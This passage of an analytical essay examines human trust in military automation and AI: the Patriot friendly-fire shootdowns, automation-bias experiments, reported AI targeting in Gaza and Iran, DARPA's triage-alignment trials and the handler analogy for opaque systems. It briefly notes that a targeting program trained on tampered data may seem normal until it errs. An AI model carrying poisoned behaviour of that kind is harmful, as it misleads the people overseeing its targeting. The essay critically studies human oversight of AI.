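The system was rarely wrong about any one aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 coalition flights during the campaign, so the batteries shot down roughly one in 20,000 of them. But only nine enemy ballistic missiles threatened the areas that Patriot was defending. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) counts two friendly aircraft among 11 engagements by US units, or 18 per cent. As with the rare rocket launchers in the invented district, a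 small error rate produced a large share of wrong targets.

The same automation also did its main job well. The board judged that Patriot had stopped eight of the nine missiles and probably the ninth. It thought a largely automatic system would be needed against a heavy missile attack, but was poorly suited to skies with over 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. The crews' trust might have been about right in the kind of war the system was designed for.

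The Army could have known this beforehand. Hawley reports that operational tests had shown Patriot misclassifying targets, but the crews' training never covered this. In an unpublished 1992 paper, he had also warned against relying on the automatic mode. The Army's board concluded that Patriot was "too lethal" for crews with such limited training, which had emphasised rote drills over judgement.

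After the shootings, an Army briefing recommended that crews operate Patriot manually, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). The Air Force went further and stopped batteries from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to get permission, so the batteries were of little use for the rest of the campaign. Luckily, no more missiles came. The Army later added false alarms like these to its training and taught crews how to question the computer's classifications, but Hawley says it did not lengthen the training much. He doubts that people can supervise such a system reliably, and regards a system with a poorly trained crew as fully automatic in practice.

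Crews can also go wrong by rejecting what a machine shows them. In 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The Navy's inquiry found that the ship's Aegis combat system had recorded a climbing aircraft with a civilian transponder code. Crew members nevertheless reported a fighter descending towards them. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) says that Aegis had correctly identified the airliner and that the crew dismissed this under extreme stress. That slightly overstates what Aegis did, since the inquiry found that it had not labelled the aircraft an airliner.

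### Does knowing about AI help?

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested whether people who know more about AI rely on it differently. They showed about 9,000 adults in nine countries pictures of aircraft, with some features hidden, and gave them 7 or 10 seconds to say whether each was friendly or hostile. Participants then received a recommendation attributed to either an AI or a human analyst, described as extensively tested or still being tested, and could change their answer. The recommendations were right or wrong at random.

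People with the least AI background (a mixture of knowledge, familiarity and experience) changed their answers an estimated 20 per cent of the time after getting advice from an AI. The figure was 25 per cent for people with a modest background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this to a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about something overestimate how well they understand it.

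The rise and fall are fairly convincing, but it's less clear that the best-informed people relied on AI appropriately. They changed their answers even less often than the beginners, who are averse to AI according to the theory. Few people had such a strong background, so the 16 per cent figure is uncertain. Changing an answer was also not necessarily a mistake, because participants identified only 53 per cent of aircraft correctly in practice rounds, so their own judgement was barely better than the random advice.

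In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The paper's summary tables show that the cadets changed 14 per cent of their answers and the civilians 23 per cent, though its discussion gives lower figures with a similar ratio, 6.5 and 11.6 per cent. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust was better calibrated and suggest that military education may be the reason.

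At least part of the difference has a simpler explanation. The cadets got 77 per cent of the practice aircraft right, compared with 52 per cent for the civilians, so they had good reason to stick to their own answers. The samples also differed in nationality and sex, and the public became much more familiar with AI in the three years between the two surveys. The two groups had almost the same average score for trust in AI, with 0.61 for the cadets and 0.59 for the civilians on a scale from 0 to 1.

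The cadets' response to information about testing is better evidence of their judgement. They changed their answers 8.5 per cent of the time when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, and 4.6 per cent when told it was still being tested. The civilians hardly distinguished between the two. Paying attention to testing is sensible, but it only helps if the description is true. In this experiment the "extensively tested" adviser was wrong as often as the other, and in 2003 the Patriot crews also believed their system was well tested.

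Cadets looking at still pictures are also in a different situation from a crew under attack or a commander running a battle. Commanders often have several systems advising them and don't see the result of a decision until later. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, simulated this with 26 video game players, who divided five aircraft between attack and defence in a naval battle. One AI advised on attack and another on defence. After a loss, players often blamed the wrong adviser and changed the wrong part of their plan. The group was small and had no military training, but the finding suggests that experience alone may not teach commanders which systems to doubt.

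### Lavender

During the war in Gaza, Israel's army used software called Lavender to help identify suspected militants. In April 2024, the magazines *+972* and *Local Call* reported that it had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said that the army approved the system after a sample check found it about 90 per cent accurate, and that reviewers sometimes spent only about 20 seconds on a name, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

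These claims come from journalists, and the army disputes them. It said it did not use AI to identify terrorists, that the system was a database for comparing intelligence sources, and that analysts had to verify each target independently. Kahn and colleagues, drawing on later reporting, also think the claim that reviewers had only seconds was probably wrong. They think the outcome reflected how much confidence human commanders required before accepting a target.

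That would move the critical decision from the reviewers to the commanders. If both reported figures were right, the machine would have marked about 3,700 of the 37,000 people by mistake, and nobody could identify them from a 90 per cent average. A commander who accepts that average without a proper check of each name has decided to rely on the machine for every name. The average matters much less if he insists on such checks.

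### A thousand targets in 24 hours

The US campaign against Iran in 2026, Operation Epic Fury, was much faster. US Central Command claimed that American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026), citing the *Washington Post*, reports that Central Command used Anthropic's language model Claude to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets on that first day. It did so through the Maven Smart System, a platform from the software company Palantir that combines sensor data and helps identify targets. The two figures are similar, but forces may not have struck every target the software proposed, and they may have struck others.

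If one team reviewed 1,000 targets in 24 hours without a break, it would have 1.4 minutes for each, not much longer than the Patriot crew had for the Tornado. Ten teams would have 14 minutes for each, enough for the ten-minute check the officer in the earlier example needed. Kane and Chaudhry also report 13,000 strikes over 38 days, an average of 342 a day, which would give ten teams 42 minutes for each. They cite a book's claim that Maven has since reached 5,000 targets in a day. At that rate, one team would have 17 seconds per target, and ten teams would have just under three minutes.

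Planning before a war can change these figures greatly. Suppose that analysts had vetted 800 of the 1,000 targets in the months before the war, and that one of the ten teams spent five minutes on each of those 800 confirming that nothing had changed. These checks would take 4,000 of the teams' combined 14,400 minutes and leave 52 minutes for each of the 200 new targets. The published totals don't separate old targets from new ones, so they can't show whether reviewers were rushed.

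A target vetted months ago also has to be vetted again, since people may have moved in or a building may have a new use. A reviewer who assumes the earlier vetting still holds could skip the five-minute review, and would then be relying on an old database as much as on any AI.

Mayer (2023) points out in *Trusting machine intelligence* that a commander who trusts a recommendation also has to trust the software that analyzed the video behind it. Mayer thinks the risks of misplaced trust are lowest for data analysis, higher for autonomous systems, and highest for software that advises commanders. A bad recommendation can shape a whole campaign, whereas a drone that misjudges a target usually hits one thing.

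### The school in Minab

A US cruise missile strike on a school in Minab, in southern Iran, killed 155 children and staff, according to Common Dreams' *As Hegseth Touts Autonomous Warfare Command, Human Rights Expert Pushes Civilian Protections*. The article mentions the strike alongside concerns about AI-powered targeting, but it doesn't report that AI selected the school, and neither the speed of the campaign nor the use of Maven shows that AI did.

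At least three explanations are possible. The software may have proposed the school as a military target, and reviewers may have approved it too readily. People may have entered the site in a database long before, when it was something else, and nobody checked again. Or the missile may have missed its intended target. Only the first would clearly be a case of relying too much on AI. In the second, the software might still have given an outdated entry higher priority, or left reviewers with less time to notice that it was outdated. To tell these apart, investigators would need to know who or what first listed the site, when someone last looked at a recent image of it, and how long the final reviewer had to check it.

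Members of Congress have begun to ask such questions. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses at a 16 September hearing said human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions that involve AI. That is their opinion about the practice in general, not a finding about Minab.

### Drones without a link

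A drone that loses contact with its operator must turn back, crash or continue on its own. Homeland Security Newswire describes two reports of drones in Ukraine that continued on their own.

In June 2026, Ukrainian drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy said that ten "Terminator" drones had lost their communications link, used onboard AI to find and attack targets, and reportedly killed Russian soldiers. A developer has an obvious interest in such a story, and the account includes no independent confirmation.

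In the second, from July, a Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. Ukrainian air defence commanders found a computer chip and cameras in the wreckage but apparently no antenna, and concluded that the drone had guided itself. Their claim is official, but it comes from one side of the war. The missing antenna is reasonable evidence that nobody was steering the drone by radio when it struck. It doesn't show that the drone chose its victims, because someone could have given it coordinates or a picture of the target before launch.

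Nobody can correct a drone like this in flight, so people decide how far to rely on it when they launch it, by limiting where and how long it may operate and what it may attack. If the reports are accurate, knowing what limits the two armies set would be more useful than knowing whether the drones were "fully autonomous".

### Making airmen comfortable

Tucker (2026) writes in *Will airmen trust AI?* that the US Air Force's future plans depend on its people being willing to use AI, and that getting leaders and operators comfortable with AI agents will require new doctrine, training and permissions.

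Senior officials have tried to lead by example. In May 2024 Frank Kendall, then secretary of the Air Force, rode in an F-16 that AI software was flying. He told the Associated Press afterwards that he had seen enough to trust the software to decide whether to launch weapons. One successful flight is very weak evidence, because by the calculation used earlier for clean test records, it can't rule out a failure rate of 95 per cent.

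Patriot's crews were comfortable with their system, so comfort is a poor goal for training. Permissions and doctrine may help more, because they can specify what an agent may do alone and when an airman must check it. Training would also have to show airmen where the system fails. The Army's training did this only after Patriot had shot down two aircraft.

### Who decides that a system is reliable enough?

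Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over this question in early 2026. Anthropic let the military use Claude for much of its work, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons and would put soldiers and civilians at risk. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. It argued that the law and its own policies already set the limits, and that a private supplier should not have a veto over military operations.

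The company refused to give way. By April it had lost a $200 million contract and was facing a government blacklist and legal battles, according to Common Dreams.

Anthropic knows how it trained the model and where it tends to fail, but it has never seen most of the classified missions and can't measure how the model performs in them. The Pentagon knows the missions, has test ranges, and answers to Congress and the courts. But Kane and Chaudhry report that the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy required it to adopt new frontier models within 30 days of release and created a board that can waive testing requirements. Directive 3000.09 still calls for realistic tests of autonomous weapons, but a month leaves little time to find out how a new model behaves in such a weapon.

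The Pentagon's point about vetoes is reasonable, since voters can't remove a company's executives. But a supplier that believes its product is unsafe for some use has a reason to say so, as a drug company would, and it can refuse to sell for that use without claiming any authority over the military. The disagreement would be easier to settle if an independent tester had measured the model's errors on the disputed tasks.

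Anthropic's limit ruled out weapons that act without a person, but not Claude's reported use in helping to choose targets in Iran for people to approve. Their approval could be a real safeguard if they had 14 minutes and a recent image, but with 1.4 minutes, the decision would depend on the model almost as completely as it does in an autonomous weapon.

One company's refusal cannot keep unreliable models out of weapons either. Kane and Chaudhry report that on 1 May the Pentagon increased the number of frontier AI suppliers cleared for its most secret networks from one to eight, without a matching increase in its capacity to evaluate their models. They think this could lead to too little trust as well as too much, because operators learn to distrust and work around a model when nobody has identified how it fails.

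## Should a machine share the priorities of the person who delegates to it?

Testing can show how often a model fails only if people agree on what counts as a failure. People often disagree about this in battlefield triage, where a medic must decide whom to treat first. Suppose he is treating a soldier with a chest wound when he hears shouting from behind a wall. He can stay with the soldier or leave to look for people who may be bleeding to death. Two experienced medics might choose differently, and nobody could show afterwards that either was wrong.

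DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, is using its *In the Moment* programme to find out whether people delegate decisions like this one more readily to an AI that shares their priorities. *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments* (Smith, Bedoya and colleagues, 2025) quotes the programme as seeking algorithms that "can assume human-off-the-loop decision-making responsibilities", which means nobody would approve each choice or stand ready to stop it.

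Turek (2024), in *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program*, defines trust as a person's willingness to delegate difficult decisions to an algorithm. He proposes scoring how closely the person and the algorithm match to establish "appropriate trust". But this score doesn't measure what the algorithm can do, so a machine could share a medic's priorities exactly and still misread a pulse.

### Matching a machine to a medic

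Researchers first give the medic a series of written scenarios, each with a hard choice. McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, use them to measure four priorities:

- Merit focus: how far someone ranks patients by their moral responsibility for the situation.
- Affiliation focus: how far someone ranks patients by their closeness to the medic's own military unit.
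- Personal safety: how far someone puts their own safety first when there is danger.
- Search or stay: how far someone prefers looking for more casualties to treating the ones at hand.

Few people choose the same way every time. Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*, who worked on earlier rounds of the programme, therefore describe each priority by a probability distribution instead of a single number. They compare the medic's distribution *P* with the machine's distribution *Q* using the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

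JSD(*P*, *Q*) = ½ D(*P* ‖ *M*) + ½ D(*Q* ‖ *M*),

where *M* is the average of *P* and *Q*, and D (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far one distribution departs from another. With logarithms to base 2, the result is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. In a simplified example, a medic puts his own unit first in 8 choices out of 10. His divergence from a machine that does so in 7 out of 10 is about 0.01, and from one that does so in 2 out of 10 it is about 0.28.

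A divergence of 0 doesn't guarantee that the medic and the machine would make the same decisions. If the medic favours his unit in five of ten cases and the machine favours it in the other five, the divergence is 0 even though they disagree every time.

The machine is usually a language model, which researchers can make give a priority high or low weight just by instructing it. For *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (Hu, Ray and colleagues, 2024), cognitive scientists wrote 62 triage scenarios whose possible answers were high or low on attributes such as fairness and risk aversion. They gave each model a definition of the attribute and a description of how someone high or low on it behaves. To make the results steadier, they sampled five answers under each instruction and counted each answer given under the opposite instruction as a vote against that answer. Their best model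 picked the intended answer 83 per cent of the time when instructed to be high on an attribute and 86 per cent when instructed to be low, compared with about 50 per cent without an instruction.

The method has since changed. Kitware, a contractor on the programme, describes in *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* how the model scores each option on each priority. A simple formula then picks the option whose scores are closest to the target.

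In the main experiment, McVay and colleagues measured each participant's priorities, then showed the participant decisions by three systems: one set to match those priorities, one set to oppose them, and a baseline model with no target. Participants rated their trust in each system and had to choose which of two they would rather delegate to.

### What the trials found

McVay and colleagues recruited 75 people from the Virginia Air National Guard and the US Army's 25th Infantry Division, 52 of them combat medics, and report results for 64. Their undated slides probably come from after April 2025, when, according to Kitware, the programme's second phase began and researchers started matching several priorities at once.

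Alignment correlated with trust at 0.22 when the decisions involved one priority and at 0.23 when they involved several, so it accounted for about 5 per cent of the variation in trust (the correlation squared). The effect on delegation looks much larger. A one-unit increase in alignment multiplied the odds of preferring the matched system by 2.75, and the "delegators" (apparently all the participants) chose it over the baseline in 85 per cent of forced choices. Kitware gives the second phase's target as 85 per cent, up from 60.

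The weak correlation is compatible with the 85 per cent preference for the matched system. Suppose one medic rates the matched system 3 and the baseline 2, while a more generous medic rates them 5 and 4. Both prefer the matched system, but most of the variation in their ratings comes from the difference between the medics. The weak correlation is therefore not a good reason to dismiss the preference. But participants in a forced choice can't keep the decision for themselves, so 85 per cent could prefer the matched system even if none of them would let either system decide.

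In earlier rounds, the evidence was weaker. Cohn and colleagues found no significant link between alignment and trust among 32 medics, doctors, nurses and paramedics. They had used about 12 questions per priority, although they estimated that an accurate profile needs 30 to 50. After they redesigned the scenarios, alignment predicted trust when the priority was saving the most lives, but not when it was patients' later quality of life. It predicted trust for both only after they rescored the same data with a method they developed after seeing the first analysis. The new method may well be better, but revising a measure until the expected link appears can also produce a link that is due to chance. The later result from McVay's team, with different priorities, is more convincing.

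Smith and colleagues tested 263 civilians with no medical training. The odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as great when the AI had made the same kind of choice as the participant. The correlations were 0.15 and 0.22 in the two groups they recruited, close to the figure for the military medics. People may simply like decision-makers who agree with them, whether or not they know anything about triage. (Smith's team also conclude that explanations helped most when people already agreed with the AI. Their estimates point the other way, if anything, and none of the effects of explanations was statistically significant.)

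In October 2025, Amy Summerville and others on the programme published a journal article, *Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes Predicts Trust and Delegation to AI Systems*. According to *Position* (Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), it found that both online participants and military triage experts were more willing to trust and delegate to AIs that they saw as making decisions as they would.

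Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) ran its own trial that month, at Merville Barracks in Colchester and at Brize Norton in Oxfordshire. Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* describes how researchers used desktop scenarios and then virtual reality to measure how much weight participants gave to merit, affiliation, and the length and quality of patients' lives. Participants then reviewed the decisions of a lead medic, whose priorities either matched or opposed their own, and said whether they would trust that medic enough to delegate. They learned only afterwards that the medic was an AI. Dstl announced no results when it described the trial in March 2026.

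Hiding the AI keeps participants' opinions about machines from affecting their answers, and Cohn's team also hid it in the earlier American rounds. But a participant who thinks she is judging a fellow medic will take a lot for granted, such as that he would notice if a patient stopped breathing. She has no such assurance about a language model. Other research doesn't establish how knowing she was judging an AI would change her answer. Smith and colleagues cite one study in which people preferred humans to machines for life-and-death decisions, and another in which they were more willing to delegate to an AI than to a person.

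### A medic who favours his own unit

McVay and de Visser (2025), in *Challenges and Choices when Evaluating Alignment in Human-AI Systems*, write that evaluators need to find out whether aligned systems are "actually better and more trusted". The trials so far bear on whether they are more trusted. Cohn and colleagues treat the alignment score as a measure of trustworthiness, which is a mistake if the medic's priorities are bad.

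Suppose a medic reaches two wounded men, a corporal from his own platoon with a broken arm and a captured enemy soldier bleeding heavily from the thigh. The medic would treat the corporal first. A machine that would do the same gets a high alignment score, and he gladly delegates to it. A machine that would treat the prisoner first gets a low score, and he trusts it less.

Article 12 of the First Geneva Convention, which protects wounded soldiers on both sides, allows priority in treatment only for urgent medical reasons. A person who delegates triage may still have more trust in a machine that puts his own side first than in one that follows this rule. He may give the machine that favors his side high marks for moral trust on Malle and Ullman's questionnaire, but those marks only show that it shares his loyalties.

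Matching can even spoil a decision that the model would otherwise get right. *ALIGN* (Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which a car has hit a thief and a person who tried to stop him. The unaligned model treated the thief first because his injuries were worse. When the researchers set the same model to value "moral desert", it treated the other person first because he had more "moral merit". The scenario is civilian, but a medic in war who gives merit great weight might likewise want a victim treated before his more badly injured attacker.

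Hu and colleagues count favouring one's own group as unfair. Their method can set a model to be fair or unfair, and a model that gives the unfair answer on request scores as correctly aligned.

DARPA's description of the programme doesn't discuss Article 12, but it suggests a reply. The programme covers situations in which experts disagree, and it includes specialists in law, policy and philosophy. A medic who leaves one man bleeding to splint another's arm is making an error, so the programme would not need to reproduce his choice. Dstl's trial is consistent with this reply, because its affiliation question assumed that all the injuries were comparable.

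That answers the case of the corporal and the prisoner, but only part of the general objection. Experts can disagree because one of them is prejudiced, so disagreement doesn't show that every answer is acceptable. Comparable injuries may not make favouritism lawful either. If neither patient needs treatment more urgently, the medic has no urgent medical reason to put his own comrade first. He could treat whoever is nearer, or toss a coin. Choosing between two soldiers of his own army may be harmless, but always choosing his own side's soldiers over equally wounded prisoners looks like the sort of preference the Convention is meant to prevent.

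In the programme's defence, researchers have to test a biased machine to learn whether people trust a machine for sharing their bias, and finding that they do would be a useful warning. But McVay and colleagues report only one correlation for all the single-priority tests, which doesn't show how affiliation affected trust. Separate figures for each priority would help, as would a count of how often medics delegated to a system whose choices a military lawyer would reject.

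*Human-Aligned AI Must Counter Overtrust* (2025) argues that AI will often need to estimate how much people overtrust it and counter that overtrust. A system built to win a medic's trust by agreeing with him increases overtrust when he is wrong.

### Choosing among lawful options

A safer design would apply the law first and the medic's priorities second. In Kitware's approach, the system picks the option whose score is closest to the medic's target. Suppose the medic's target for affiliation is 0.8, treating the corporal scores 0.9 and treating the prisoner scores 0.1. The distances from the target are 0.1 and 0.7, so the system treats the corporal. If it first removed every option that makes a more urgent patient wait for a less urgent one, it could treat only the prisoner, whatever the target was.

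The filter works only as well as the system judges urgency, and the system could misjudge it. A filter for an officer's strikes would also be much harder to build, because no simple ranking can determine whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive.

Some choices would remain after the filter, and shared priorities could help with those. Suppose the medic who hears shouting behind the wall could raise his patient's chance of survival from 60 to 90 per cent by staying. If he searches, he has an even chance of finding someone whose chance of survival he could raise from 30 to 90 per cent. Either choice saves 0.3 lives on average, and he can give a medical reason for both. If a medic has to operate while a machine directs his assistants, it would help him to know that the machine will search when he would have, because he can then plan around it without stopping to ask.

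It is less clear which of a medic's decisions the machine should copy. McVay and colleagues report that the written assessment predicted how participants behaved in a more realistic virtual-reality exercise, including whom they treated first and whom they evacuated. This is good evidence that the assessment measures something real. But a medic may not endorse everything he does under pressure. Keswani and colleagues suggest that a doctor might want an AI that decides as she would when calm and rested.

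Keswani's team also asked 150 Americans to choose between equally accurate AIs. In 5 of 16 areas, including medical allocation and military targeting, a majority preferred one that reasons as a thoughtful, informed person would. The team stresses that such preferences alone don't justify using AI in those areas. The question also assumed equal accuracy, which a medic in the field can't take for granted. The team acknowledges that an AI that reasons differently can catch errors people miss. A machine set to copy the medic is less likely to flag his habits, such as staying too long with patients he can't save.

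Sometimes the priorities that should count are the patient's rather than those of the doctor who delegates. McVay and colleagues suggest that later systems could act for patients by taking their lifestyle and treatment priorities into account. Matching the software to the doctor's priorities could repeat the problem McDougall described of ranking treatments by values the patient may not share. A conscious patient can also tell the doctor what she wants and correct the software if it has misunderstood her.

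## Can people handle opaque systems as they handle working dogs?

DARPA's programme tries to make a machine decide as the person delegating to it would, but Wood's proposal doesn't require this. A soldier who works with a combat assault dog, which attacks on command, doesn't share its priorities and knows it may disobey. He still depends on it because he has worked with it for months and can usually tell when something is wrong. Wood thinks people should work with opaque AI in the same way, as "handlers" rather than "users".

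On this view, trust comes more from familiarity than from technical knowledge. Wood points out that pet owners often trust their animals more than an animal psychologist would, although the psychologist better understands why animals behave as they do. He concedes in a footnote that owners, though often able to tell when something is "off", are not always good at predicting what their pets will do, and that prediction also takes some technical knowledge. This is a large concession, because a handler's main job is to predict when the machine will go wrong.

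### Dogs, child soldiers and centaurs

A dog's body limits what it can do, as hardware limits a machine, and its training shapes how it acts. If someone throws a stick, a hunting retriever will charge after it through whatever is in the way, while a guide dog will first make sure its owner is safe. Both fetch the stick, and Wood compares the difference in how they do it to a difference in software.

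Other writers have compared autonomous weapons to child soldiers. Wood thinks the comparison is partly right, but that the moral and legal wrongs of using child soldiers taint the discussion. A terrified child is also less predictable than any weapon an army could lawfully use.

Military writers increasingly prefer the centaur, half man and half horse, as an image of people and machines working as one. Wood accepts that this image has helped to improve human-machine teams. But a centaur is a single creature, whereas a drone that has lost its link to its operator may do something the operator never intended. Like a handler who has let his dog off the leash, the operator of such a drone directs it in advance instead of controlling it from moment to moment.

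The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof (2018) argues in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and the Limits of Analogy* that comparing these systems to weapons, combatants, child soldiers or animal combatants misrepresents traits that matter in law. She rejects all these usual comparisons for legal purposes, though she grants that analogies make a new technology easier to understand and help lawyers extend existing law to cover it.

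Crootof's article for Just Security shows how this confuses the debate. People who want a ban say autonomous weapons can't follow the targeting rules, which usually apply to combatants, but then ask for the ban under a treaty on weapons. Their opponents say the law on weapons is enough, but then argue that the machines may be more humane than soldiers. Crootof admits she has added to the confusion herself.

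She also thinks that picturing the technology as a single body makes it harder to foresee how it might develop, and that the technology needs new laws. Her objection doesn't defeat Wood's proposal, because he uses the dog mainly to work out how people should train and work with machines. But it is a good reason not to use the analogy to settle legal questions, such as who is liable for a mistake.

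### From design to repair

Wood discusses the handler's role at four stages of a system's life. At the design stage, developers can build in information that a handler will understand, such as a record of the system's steps that people can check for mistakes. He considers such information helpful but not essential, since dog handlers manage without it.

Wood's proposal differs most from ordinary practice in its second stage, training. He wants handlers to be present while developers train the system, so that they see what data the developers use, what mistakes the system makes, and how the developers correct them. Handlers should also try to trick or "break" it. An officer might park a farm truck under netting, then tie a drainpipe to its roof, and keep altering it until the software classifies it as a rocket launcher. Wood observes that nobody can buy a trained dog and fully expect it to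 listen, and he thinks the same is true of a finished AI.

An army that commissions its own weapon could involve its soldiers in the weapon's training. This would be much harder for a clinic whose mammogram software is also on sale to hundreds of others, or for a military unit using a language model that a company trained for the general public. Users there could still test the finished product for failures on their own images or problems, but they would have had no part in training it.

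Once the system is in use, officers may order a handler to use it for a task. The handler has to judge whether that use would be lawful and safe, and must halt a strike if it would not. Wood also thinks this arrangement makes clear who is responsible for the result, but other philosophers disagree.

After each use, the handler helps technicians find out what went wrong and learns what they have changed. Wood thinks handlers should have some say in whether and how to retrain the system, because they will have to answer for its later mistakes.

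### Where machines differ from dogs

Something that confuses one dog may not confuse another, but 200 drones running the same program could all mistake a snow-covered bus for a launcher on the same morning. Their handlers would have no time to learn from the first mistake. Wood accepts this difference and concludes that networked machines need much closer ties to their handlers than dogs do.

Machines also fail for different reasons than dogs do. A dog may bite the wrong person out of fear or frenzy, and the problem is often limited to that situation. An AI may fail because of a programming error, enemy jamming or tampered training data, and a single mistake may be a sign of a much wider fault. The handler therefore has to watch for different warnings, and there may be none. Handlers can usually see that a dog is frightened, but a targeting program trained on tampered data may seem normal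 until it picks the wrong target.

A dog and its handler can also show each other sincerity, which Wood doubts a machine can do. He thinks this matters because sincerity can make the other facets of trust more stable.

The last difference concerns the people, since soldiers can become attached to machines. Wood quotes a 2009 news report about bomb-disposal troops to show how strong this attachment can be. One soldier brought in a damaged robot with tears in his eyes and asked the repair shop to put "Scooby-Doo" back together. Another ran 50 metres under machine-gun fire to retrieve a robot. Armies use such robots partly to keep soldiers out of danger, so a soldier who risks his life for one defeats that purpose.

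Wood suggests that handlers could get to know a program, which the army would then load into whatever drone or vehicle was available, so they would keep the same AI if the vehicle was lost. This fits how armies now use drones. *What, Why and When?* (Rickli, Mantellassi and Ladetto, 2024), a study of military human-machine teams, cites an estimate that Ukraine was losing over 10,000 drones a month, too many for anyone to get to know each one.

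But the handler might then become attached to the program. If its developers wanted to replace it with a safer version, he might resist because he liked the old one, and under Wood's proposal he would have a say in the decision. Wood expects that each new generation of soldiers will still find it hard to strike the right balance between bonding and detachment. He also acknowledges a worry that comparing AI to a familiar animal could make people scrutinise it less.

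### When is a gut feeling worth trusting?

Wood expects handlers to develop reliable "gut feelings" about their machines, which would serve as warnings when there is no time to read an explanation. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman, who had studied errors of intuition, and Gary Klein, who had studied its successes, agreed on two conditions for trusting a professional's intuition. The environment must be regular enough to provide valid cues, and people must have had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn those cues.

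Some nurses in newborn intensive care units could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood test came back positive, although at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers questioned them about particular cases and identified the cues, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature. They then designed a programme to teach the cues to new nurses. Armies and hospitals could likewise question the people who are best at handling a machine and teach new handlers the cues they use, instead of leaving each new handler to learn them alone.

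When the conditions do not hold, people can become confident without becoming skilled. In the 1950s Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, and felt that he got to know them and could predict how each would do. Results from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no value. A handler could feel just as sure about a machine, but Kahneman and Klein conclude that such confidence does not reliably show that a judgement is right.

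They describe medicine as a fairly regular environment and compare warfare to poker, in which good moves improve the odds without guaranteeing success. Those descriptions are about how predictable patients and battles are, but a handler also has to learn when the machine will be wrong, and some kinds of error are much easier to learn to predict than others.

A radiologist could probably learn to recognise her software's false alarms. In the invented screening programme, 994 of the 1,048 flags are false, so she would see plenty of them. Further tests would settle most within weeks, though the clinic would have to send her the results. She has far less chance to learn what a wrong "clear" looks like. If she reads 5,000 cleared images a year, about three will show a cancer the software missed, and she may not hear about those for two years.

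Kahneman and Klein discuss a 1992 review that found expertise among photo interpreters but poor performance among intelligence analysts. An officer who uses targeting software might therefore learn to sense when it has mistaken a truck for a launcher in a clear image, especially on a test range where he can walk over and look. He is less likely to learn to sense which proposed targets matter to a campaign, because the effects of a strike appear late and have many other possible causes.

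Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century doctor who had hunches about which patients would soon develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, but he did not wash his hands, so he infected them and seemed to be right. Similarly, an officer who destroys a truck on a hunch may record it as a launcher if nobody inspects the wreck, and then trust his next hunch more. If he holds the machine back, he won't learn what it would have done unless it keeps running without firing and records its choices.

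Wood's training stage could supply much of the missing feedback. A clinic could show the radiologist 500 old images, including 100 cancers that the software had wrongly cleared, and tell her after each one whether it showed cancer. She would see as many of the software's misses in a few days as she otherwise would in 30 years.

An army could also test whether familiarity with a weapon helps a handler predict its failures. Suppose it runs the weapon 200 times on a range, and before each run the handler says whether he would hold it back. The weapon fails in 20 runs, and he holds it back in 40. If he chose those 40 at random, he would catch about 4 of the failures. If he catches 15, his judgement is useful, although he also holds the weapon back 25 times unnecessarily. If he catches 5, his judgement is little better than guessing, however long he has worked with the weapon.

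A software update can undo this kind of skill, because intuition works only while the cues keep their meaning. A dog's habits usually change slowly, but a program can change overnight. Suppose the radiologist has learned that the software's marks near the edge of an image are almost always false alarms, and an update fixes that fault. If she keeps dismissing those marks, she will miss cancers that the software has correctly found.

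The clinic could run both versions on the same 1,000 stored images and show her every image on which they disagree. She can study 12 disagreements in an afternoon, but if there are 200, she should treat the new version as software she doesn't know. Soldiers may never get to know a language model if the Pentagon follows its strategy of adopting new frontier models within 30 days of their release.

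### Teammate or tool?

Wood wants handlers to see the machine as a collaborator so that they stay alert to what it might do. Armed forces increasingly talk about machines this way too. Rickli and colleagues attribute this to three things: there are more and more robots on battlefields, armies want them to be more autonomous, and they still fail in surprising ways and need people alongside them. But the preface to their study questions the word "team", since team members usually share a goal and feel solidarity with one another.

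*Human control of AI systems* (Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo, 2024) compares teaming with supervision as ways to control systems built on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most chatbots. Wood cites the article in support of treating AI as a teammate. Teaming is attractive because a supervisor who only watches and occasionally steps in has a job that Bainbridge argued people do badly.

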